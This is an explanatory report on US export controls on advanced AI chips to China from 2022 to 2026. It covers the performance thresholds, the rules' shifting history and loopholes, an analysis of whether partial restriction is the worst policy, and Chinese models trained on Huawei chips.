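# The "messy middle" of US chip controls on China: whether partial restriction works, and how one could tell

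## How US chip controls work and what they still allow

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and of the memory and machines China would need to make its own. These restrictions are export controls, which forbid sending an item to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. At every stage, Chinese firms could still lawfully buy some American AI chips or rent them abroad. Critics call the result a "messy middle", in which Chinese firms still train large models, increasingly on Chinese chips, while American firms lose sales. Others defend partial restriction because they think slowing China is worthwhile even if stopping it isn't possible.

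### Why AI needs special chips

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying and adding them. Each calculation is simple, but there are an enormous number of them. Most can happen at the same time, so the work suits a chip that does thousands of small calculations in parallel. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, first made such chips for computer games. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), it turned to AI after the success of AlexNet, a program that University of Toronto researchers built on Nvidia chips in 2012 and that learned to recognise what is in a photograph.

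Compute means the computing power available for AI work, or the amount a job uses. Engineers measure a job's compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the controls began, can in theory do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If 40% of the theoretical power goes to useful model calculations, a share known as utilization, one H100 would need about 480 years for the job, and 10,000 of them would need about two and a half weeks.

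A buyer with worse chips can partly make up for it by using more of them, so the number of chips matters as well as their quality. The speed of the links between chips also matters, because the chips must constantly exchange results while they train a model.

Training starts with pre-training, the largest stage, and continues with post-training, the later stages that refine the model. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it places different demands on a chip than training does. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each token, so the limit is often memory speed rather than arithmetic speed. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),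 says HBM makes memory more than 130 times faster, raising its speed from 25 gigabytes a second with conventional memory to 3.35 terabytes a second.

Training and inference overlap in practice. In much of today's post-training, the model generates a large number of attempts at a problem, and a scoring program rewards the good ones. Generating the attempts is inference, so a chip that is good only at inference still helps a developer build a better model.

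### Who makes the chips, and why US law reaches Taiwan

Nvidia and its American rival AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them. Foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs, do that, and the most advanced chips usually come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to CSIS, SK Hynix of South Korea had 53% of the HBM market in 2023, Samsung 38% and the American company Micron 9%. Foundries and memory makers depend in turn on a few equipment suppliers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. ASML's lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto silicon. Chip designers also need specialised software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA.

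China has its own firms at several of these steps. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and the foundry SMIC manufactures chips for Huawei. But nearly all the leading suppliers are in the United States or friendly countries. The forum post *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* describes the US strategy as a search for chokepoints, places in the supply chain where a few governments could together shut China out.

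US export controls cover an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai even if it never enters the United States. This is because of the foreign direct product rule, which applies the controls to products made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC makes its chips partly with American machines, so they fall under the rule. On the same basis, BIS can forbid TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make advanced chips for Huawei, a Chinese one.

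A foundry covered by US rules may still not know who its customer is. Huawei long used two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, as fronts to order Ascend processors from TSMC, according to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China.

### How the rules measure a chip

To control powerful chips BIS first had to define "powerful". Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

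TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers used

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It does half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length puts chips built for different bit lengths on one scale. If a chip's TPP varies with the bit length, the highest value counts.

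Memory does not enter the formula, and neither do the links between chips. The makers' published specifications show how much that can hide:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | about 2,615 | about 20,900 | 6.0 |
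| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 8.0 |

The first three belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic power but faster memory, which makes it poor for pre-training but good for inference. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, close to the estimate of six cited in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. How much more powerful the H200 is therefore depends on whether it is used for pre-training or inference.

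### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In September 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. He called the method "small yard, high fence", meaning tight limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, therefore covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 (equal to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second) and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second.

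Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market as a near-copy of the H100, with the same processing speed but slower links between chips. CSIS gives its link speed as 300 gigabytes a second and *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* gives it as 400, both well within the legal limit. BIS had treated link speed as a bottleneck, but it turned out to be the easiest specification to change. The rule also mainly covered buyers inside China, so Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could still buy restricted chips.

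A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dealt with both problems. BIS dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. The rule also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they had a high performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Without the density test, a seller could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit. BIS also added licence requirements for 43 more countries through which chips might reach China. From 17 November 2023, deliveries anywhere outside the United States to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence.

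Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers at the time that if they redesigned a chip to get around the threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia did so with the H20, which scored 2,368. The new rule's lowest tier began at 2,400 for a chip of that density, so the H20 stayed legal until April 2025.

Renting chips remotely also stayed legal, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still use one in another country. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

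In December 2024 BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E, an enhanced second-generation type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and all newer types. Huawei's best AI processors then relied on HBM2E from Samsung, and Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered making it. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of firms that need a licence to receive American goods. But the memory ban came late enough for Chinese firms to build up stocks, as Rhodium Group points out. It also covered only memory sold as a separate part, so the H20 could still enter China with HBM attached.

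The most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), hardly operated at all. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it was issued five days before President Biden left office and sorted the world into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan could buy chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost shut out, and everyone else, including Singapore and Malaysia, faced a yearly cap on total processing power. The cap was meant to make diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a barred buyer through false paperwork or third countries, harder by limiting how many chips could reach the places where it starts. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most capable unpublished models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

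The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a new worldwide provision, so that announcement left exporters unsure whether BIS had stopped enforcing the old requirement along with the new ones. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. It also allowed legitimate data centres to keep using the chips they already had.

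### The reversal on the H20 and the H200

Until 2025 each new rule was tighter than the last, but then policy began to move in both directions. On 9 April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence. The United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% that day, and China had shortly before restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers worldwide need for magnets. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

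Some officials said the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Rhodium Group saw a change of principle. The Biden administration had tried to hold China's access at a fixed level while American chips improved. Under the new "sliding scale", the permitted level would rise as Chinese chips got better, so that Nvidia could always offer something more attractive than Huawei. Rhodium doubted this would work, since the Chinese government would have one more reason to improve its own chips if doing so loosened American controls.

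The US soon loosened its controls considerably. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for what the law firm Pillsbury describes as a 25% fee for the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial, which meant exporters could apply but should expect to be refused. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just above the MI325X's figures of about 20,900 and 6,000, and they exclude Blackwell chips such as the B200.

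An applicant must meet many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, exports must not delay American orders, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name any remote users in China and seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. According to Tang and Tran, the testing also serves to raise revenue. A finished H200 would ordinarily go straight from Taiwan to China, but sending it through an American laboratory makes it an import, on which the government can charge a 25% tariff.

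Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, doubted that the sales could be controlled, because American officials can do little to check who uses a chip once it is in China, and civilian and military customers there are hard to tell apart. They cited an estimate that the rule would allow sales of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

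A US licence does not guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government also has a say over imports. In November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

### What is open in December 2026

Officials left some of the remaining openings on purpose. BIS wrote the H200 rule to allow sales, and the controls have left out ordinary chips since 2022. Other openings come from the wording of a rule or from weak enforcement. For example, a Chinese-owned company in the United States can buy AI chips there without a licence because the chips don't leave the country. McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours strict controls, calls this a loophole in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

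Remote access is harder to classify. BIS wrote its cloud opinions long before anyone trained large language models, but it knew for years that they allowed chips to be rented remotely, and it narrowed them only with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule requires a licence once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for five countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

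BIS could also change its ban on the best chips, the Blackwell line, without a public comment period, as it did with its policy on the H200. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would write the Blackwell restrictions into law for at least 18 months.

In the table, "barred" includes cases where a company may apply for a licence but BIS presumes that it will refuse.

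| Route to advanced chips or compute | Status in December 2026 | What remains open, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips to China | Barred | Smuggling: enforcement |
| H200, MI325X and weaker controlled chips such as the H20, shipped from the US to China | Licensed case by case; volume cap; 25% charge on H200-class chips | Approved sales: on purpose |
| The same chips, shipped to China from a third country | Barred | Smuggling: enforcement |
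| Controlled chips to Chinese-owned companies outside both China and the US | Barred | Shell companies that hide a Chinese owner: enforcement |
| AI chips to Chinese-owned companies inside the US | Free | The purchase itself: drafting |
| AI chips to other buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | Licensed since 19 November 2026 | Exemption for US-headquartered buyers: on purpose |
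| Chinese firms renting more than 12,000,000 TPP from a data centre abroad | Licensed since 19 November 2026 | 90 days for existing providers to obtain a licence: on purpose |
| Chinese firms renting less than that | Free | Small rentals: on purpose. Large jobs split among unconnected data centres: drafting |
| HBM2E and newer memory, sold separately to China | Barred | Memory already mounted on a licensed chip: on purpose |
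| Advanced AI chips made by TSMC or Samsung for Chinese designers | Barred | Orders through front companies: enforcement |
| Chipmaking machines to China | The most advanced barred; some older lithography machines free | Machines for ordinary chips: on purpose. Their use for advanced chips: drafting and enforcement |
| Chips below all the performance limits | Free | Ordinary trade: on purpose |

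## The argument that partial controls are the worst choice

Critics of this mix of bans, licences and gaps argue that it is worse than either a strict policy or a lenient one. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The controls leave Chinese developers enough compute, on Chinese or foreign chips, to train large models.
2. The controls still cost American firms sales and push China to replace American chips.
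3. A stricter or a looser policy would do better.
4. So the present policy is the worst of the three.

"Messy middle" is a loose label for this view, and the people who come closest to stating it object to different things. Two law professors, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), give the fullest version in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*. They call the current controls "the worst of both worlds" because key technology leaks to China while lost sales weaken American firms' incentive to invest. They blame a change in who funds research. In 1960 the US government funded 65% of American research and development, and NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production, so firms had little reason to fight their biggest backer over sales to the Soviet Union. By 2024 the government's share had fallen to 19%, and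 many leading firms had large Chinese markets to protect. Now, when the government tightens controls, these firms lobby to loosen them, and Chinese buyers stock up during the lax periods.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses the same phrase for a narrower complaint, that US policy is inconsistent. By April 2026 President Trump had relaxed controls on chips such as the H200 while Congress was pushing to tighten them, and suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan could not plan for either. A partial policy that stayed the same for five years would not have this problem.

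*Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) makes the argument most bluntly. Its subtitle says the dumbest possible choice is to "compromise and build your house in the middle of the street". The piece is a discussion for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, and its speakers wanted much stricter controls and thought that tightening in stages was self-defeating. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said that China's share of purchases from major makers of chipmaking machines rose from about 30% to as much as 49% after October 2022, because Chinese buyers realised they could still get what they needed. Greg Allen of CSIS said Chinese buyers had bought three to five years' worth of machines because they expected further rules. If that is right, partial controls increased toolmakers' sales, at least for a time, which is the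 opposite of premise 2.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, forecasts a "muddled path" between selling more to China and enforcing the controls strictly. Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of White House advisers to keep the United States from committing to either. Rhodium thinks this path "carries its own costs" but doesn't rank it as the worst option.

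Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, and both have some support. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the sales lost to the 2025 restrictions on the H20 at $15 billion, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's CEO says attempts to control chip exports to China*. Premise 3 is harder to test because it compares the present policy with policies that nobody has tried, and because "better" depends on what the controls are for.

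### What the controls are for

In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the first controls mainly on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited a human rights concern, China's use of AI to track citizens. The rule's stated purpose was to "limit" China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to develop AI, for uses contrary to American security and foreign policy interests.

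That purpose is narrower than the rule, which applied to civilian buyers throughout China. BIS explained that under its policy of military-civil fusion, China works to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, so an exporter often cannot tell where a product will end up. Even opponents of broad chip controls tend to accept the military aim. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease" but agrees that the government should keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese weapons. Outsiders cannot easily observe whether the controls achieve this. Many military uses also probably need far fewer chips than a company serving hundreds of millions of people, so a commercially small leak could matter a great deal.

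The White House also had a broader aim of widening the American lead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) rejected an older policy of staying only "a couple of generations ahead" and called for as large a lead as possible. He also pointed to that year's controls on Russia as a sign that export controls could wear down an adversary's existing abilities over time, as well as prevent it from gaining new ones. The lead was still an aim in November 2026, when John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, said that BIS's rule restricting remote access would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

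Delaying Chinese AI is different from widening the American lead, because a lead depends on both countries' progress. If the controls set back Chinese developers and American firms by six months each, they would delay China without widening the lead. Premise 2 therefore matters much more to someone who wants a lead than to someone who only wants a delay. Many descriptions of the controls name delay as the goal. Chatham House describes the goal as slowing China to give the United States more time, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* calls impeding China's progress on AI "a central goal". Steinfeld (2025) writes that the Biden administration saw chip restrictions as key to hampering China's technical development and, by extension, its military. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours strict controls, judges their success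 by delay. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) says the controls exist to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress at the frontier and were never meant to erase it.

Critics often assume a more ambitious aim, to stop China from training frontier models at all. The nearest thing to an official statement of this aim is Raimondo's warning, quoted in *Picking losers*, about any redesigned chip that "enables [China] to do AI". Huang seems to have had this aim in mind in May 2025 when he called the controls "a failure" on the grounds that Chinese researchers were still doing AI research.

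In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that a single well-equipped laboratory would be enough to defeat an attempt to block China from frontier AI. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but he thought these totals mattered less than whether China could gather enough chips in one place. The largest American training runs then used about 100,000 chips, and he judged that China could already match that. Because a frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030, he wanted the controls to make frontier development more expensive for China rather than aim for "a perfect embargo".

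Some defenders of the controls also want to limit China's ability to run AI models across its whole economy, which is a separate matter from training a good one. FDD says Chinese laboratories are often late in deploying frontier AI at scale, and counts this as an intended result. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If the controls work in this way, Chinese firms will serve fewer users than they otherwise would, or charge them more. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) found hints of this. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model, presumably for lack of chips. But press reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle, so poor management may have been as much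 of a problem as scarcity.

The last aim, keeping China dependent on American chips, instead favors selling more of them. Howard Lutnick hoped to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and his colleagues made the same case for selling as many chips as possible, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* describes two ways this might work. Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC would struggle to find buyers, and Chinese programmers would keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, making it harder to switch later.

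The Chinese government can prevent both. Tang and Tran cite reports that it has tied approval of some foreign chips to purchases of Chinese ones in a 70:30 ratio, and they expect imports to serve as a "temporary bridge" while Chinese factories expand. AI Frontiers argues that controls on chipmaking machines have kept China dependent, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia's without the best machines. Someone who wants China to remain dependent therefore has reason to sell it chips while refusing to sell it the machines that make them.

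The government has never chosen among these aims. Every H200 sold to China serves the aim of dependence but undermines the aim of blocking. Tang and Tran say it is unresolved whether the United States wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or merely shape the conditions in which they grow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States both to the "global adoption of American technology" and to stopping rivals from exploiting it. Critics can make any policy look like a failure by judging it against a different aim in each complaint.

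### What follows if China can still train large models

The table shows what premise 1, if true, would mean for each aim. The compute gap is the ratio of American firms' computing power to Chinese firms', and the capability lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it.

| Aim | What would count as success | What premise 1 implies |
|---|---|---|
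| Block frontier training | No Chinese developer trains a model on the scale of the best American ones | Failure, if "large" means frontier scale |
| Delay Chinese AI | Chinese models reach a given level later than they would have without controls | Nothing by itself |
| Widen the American lead | The compute gap or capability lag is larger than it would have been | Nothing by itself |
| Deny the military | Chinese forces get less AI computing power than they would have, or get it later | Complete denial is unlikely; a reduction is possible |
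| Limit large-scale use | Chinese firms run AI for fewer users, or at a higher cost, than they would have | Little, since running models for users needs further compute |
| Keep China dependent | Chinese developers keep choosing American chips when Chinese ones are available | Failure if the compute is Chinese; partial success if it is American |

Arguments about particular models often don't specify what the controls were meant to achieve. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon* reports the Chinese company Z.ai's claim that it trained its GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Huawei chips and no Nvidia ones. The article concludes that the controls have "evidently failed". If the claim is true and the aim was to prevent such a model, they did fail. If the aim was delay, one would need to know when Z.ai could have released the model with a free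 choice of Nvidia chips, and how good it would have been.

A country can have enough compute to train a model and still fall behind. A developer with 10,000 H100s could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section in about two and a half weeks. A developer with 2,500 H100s, or an equivalent number of weaker chips, would need about ten weeks. Both can train the model, so premise 1 holds for both. In a year, though, the first could complete about 20 such runs and the second about five. Developers learn a lot from failed runs, so the second would probably improve its models more slowly.

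A Chinese developer with less compute might still keep up if it found ways to do more with each training run. Chatham House argues on this basis that hardware controls will largely fail to slow China, since developers can also improve their models through better algorithms and design. It accepts that the controls have limited Chinese firms' compute. The argument that controls cause little delay therefore depends on greater efficiency making up for most of the missing compute, and the existence of a large Chinese model doesn't establish that it does.

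Defenders of the controls can make the opposite mistake. FDD argues that the black market for chips "proves that export controls bite", because smugglers charge large markups. A markup shows that buyers want more chips than they can get legally, but not how many months the shortage has set them back. FDD also counts Chinese models' lag behind American ones as the intended outcome, but China might have lagged without any controls. A six-month lag would be a success only if the lag would have been shorter without them.

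For chipmaking, AI Frontiers makes a better comparison by considering what would have happened without the controls. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the kind needed for the most advanced chips, in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. The article's argument, which is speculative, is that SMIC would then have bought many more and might have become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. For AI models, the article mostly compares Chinese benchmark scores with American ones, so its conclusion that the controls have not seriously slowed Chinese models is less secure.

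### When the middle is worst

Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, partial controls are not necessarily the worst choice. That depends on how quickly benefits and costs grow as controls get stricter.

This example uses invented numbers to measure each policy's value to the United States, with a policy of no restriction set at zero. Full restriction brings benefits of 100 and costs of 70, for a net benefit of 30. The table gives four possibilities for partial restriction.

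| Invented case | Benefit of partial restriction | Cost of partial restriction | Net benefit | Rank of partial restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most benefits come near full denial; most costs come with any restriction | 10 | 50 | −40 | Worst |
| Benefits and costs both grow in proportion to restriction | 50 | 35 | 15 | Between the other two |
| Early restrictions bring most of the benefit; later ones bring most of the cost | 70 | 25 | 45 | Best |
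| As in the row above, but the government keeps changing the rules | 40 | 45 | −5 | Worst |

In general, partial restriction comes last only if two things are true:

benefit of partial < cost of partial

benefit of full − benefit of partial > cost of full − cost of partial

The first line means that going from no restriction to partial restriction does more harm than good. The second means that going from partial to full restriction does more good than harm.

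Most critics believe only one of these. ITIF and Huang believe something like the first, but they think even stricter chip controls would be worse. The ChinaTalk speakers believe the second, but they don't want to abolish the controls, and Schneider called the first round "excellent". Both groups therefore see the middle as the second-best option. Premise 3 obscures this disagreement by joining the two claims with "or". The conclusion follows only if a stricter policy and a looser one would each be better than the present one, and combining complaints from opposite sides does not show that.

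The case for the first row of the table depends on thresholds. If China needs only one laboratory with enough chips, as Harithas argues, halving its national supply may achieve almost nothing as long as that laboratory still gets enough. But he also expects the number of chips needed to rise steeply. If Chinese supply grew more slowly than this number, a policy that did little in 2025 could do a great deal by 2030 without becoming any stricter.

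The argument also requires that partial controls fall short of the threshold. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think the first country to fully automate this process could gain a decisive lead, while Huang expects just another step in AI's development. If Anthropic is right, the benefits of the controls may be close to all-or-nothing. But in a close race, a delay of a few months could decide the outcome, and partial controls might cause that delay. When nobody knows where the threshold is, it makes sense to average over the possibilities. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between no restriction and full restriction, going halfway gives a 50% chance of crossing it. The expected benefit is then 50, as in the second row, and the middle is no longer the worst choice.

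Diminishing returns are also plausible, because a ban on direct sales removes the largest and most reliable supply first. FDD says the remaining chips arrive in small, irregular batches, often at large markups and without warranties, which makes it hard to build a large training cluster. But SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts suggests that the remaining supply was not so small, which weakens the case for the third row.

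Lost sales should grow roughly in step with the number of chips barred. But even a mild restriction could lead China to decide to replace American suppliers, because it is a warning of harsher ones. ITIF argues that the controls gave Chinese firms both a stronger incentive and a larger market. FDD replies that China has wanted its own chip industry since at least 2014. ITIF's own figures partly support FDD's point, since they begin with a state chip fund of 139 billion yuan in that year. Later funds were larger, at 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, so the controls may have strengthened an existing ambition.

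The fourth row may best describe the complaint that Chatham House shares with Bloomfield and Gordon. Chinese firms can stock up while the rules are loose, which reduces the benefit of tightening them later. American firms cannot count on the Chinese market even in years when they may sell to it. ITIF objects that the H20 ban punished Nvidia for complying with the earlier rules. The Wire China reported that much of the industry was questioning the "continual moving of the goalposts". In July 2025 Rhodium Group found that the Trump administration was pursuing containment and sales at the same time because it lacked coordination. These are good arguments against changing the rules so often, but a stable partial policy could avoid most of the harm.

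### Most of the alternatives are also partial

Few people in this debate want either no controls or a complete ban. ITIF and Brookings both deliberately propose partial restrictions. ITIF would sell China more AI chips but keep the controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips.

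Full restriction may not be possible. *US Chips and China*, from the think tank CEPA, argues that nobody can separate the two countries' chip industries cleanly. The United States licensed TSMC to keep shipping American equipment to its factories in China, which CEPA calls "a concession to reality" because a refusal would have hurt American toolmakers and the many industries that use ordinary Chinese-made chips. But AI chips are a much smaller target than the whole industry. One expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* believes the United States could reduce AI chip smuggling to negligible levels by requiring technology that verifies a chip's location, and that it lacks only the political will.

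Rhodium's two scenarios are more realistic than an all-or-nothing choice. In one, the United States lets Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium estimates that this second scenario would double the compute gap in 2027, from six times to twelve. Rhodium thinks either policy would first have to close off smuggling and unregulated rental, because the United States can't bargain over access or deny it while Chinese firms can get it by other means.

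Bloomfield and Gordon propose tighter controls and tax credits for the industries that lose sales. The credits would help pay for research that Chinese customers used to fund and give firms less reason to lobby against the controls. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost instead, and some of the money would go to the richest companies in the world. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this objection "has some force", but think the government could aim the credits narrowly at research.

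## Training large models on Chinese chips

Those who think the controls have failed often point to models that Chinese companies built on Chinese chips. News reports about such models tend to mix up four claims, which get harder to achieve down the list:

1. A finished model runs on Chinese chips (inference).
2. A developer refined an existing model on Chinese chips (post-training).
3. A developer trained a model from scratch on Chinese chips (pre-training).
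4. A developer used Chinese chips to pre-train one of the world's leading models.

A model that runs well on Huawei chips may have been trained on Nvidia chips, so inference is weak evidence that China could build large models without American hardware. Post-training is only slightly better evidence, because it usually takes far less compute than pre-training and much of it is inference, which many copies of the model can do independently.

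On 17 June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen 2026) said that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but that nobody was known to have pre-trained a top Chinese model on them. The table lists the main cases up to December 2026, including one that Meituan announced two weeks after Shen wrote.

| Model | Date | Chinese chips | Stages on Chinese chips | Who says so |
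|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 8,192 Ascend | All training | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | All training | Huawei |
| GLM-Image (Z.ai) | January 2026 | Ascend, number not given | All training | Z.ai |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | Seven makes, including Ascend | Inference; training disputed | Z.ai for inference |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Ascend | Inference; some training, stage not given | DeepSeek, Huawei and press reports |
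| DeepSeek V4-Pro, refined by a Huawei-led group | June 2026 | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training | Shenzhen city government |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | About 50,000, make not given | All training, and inference | Meituan; number partly from the press |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | November 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All training | Press reports of the release |

### Huawei's Pangu models

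Huawei was the first to describe pre-training at this scale on its own chips. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), its engineers report training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. The model is dense, which means it uses every parameter for every token, so the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The engineers report a utilization of over 50%, and test results competitive with DeepSeek's R1, then one of China's best models.

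Most large models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This reduces computation but makes it harder to keep the chips busy. The parts of the model, called experts, sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data, and a chip holding a frequently used expert gets more work than the others. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained such a model, with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. Utilization started at 18.9% on about 4,000 chips and reached 30% on about 6,000. Huawei's engineers raised it by making the chips calculate while data was still in transit and by moving experts between chips to even out the load. They had also simulated about 10,000 possible designs to choose a model shape that suited the Ascend.

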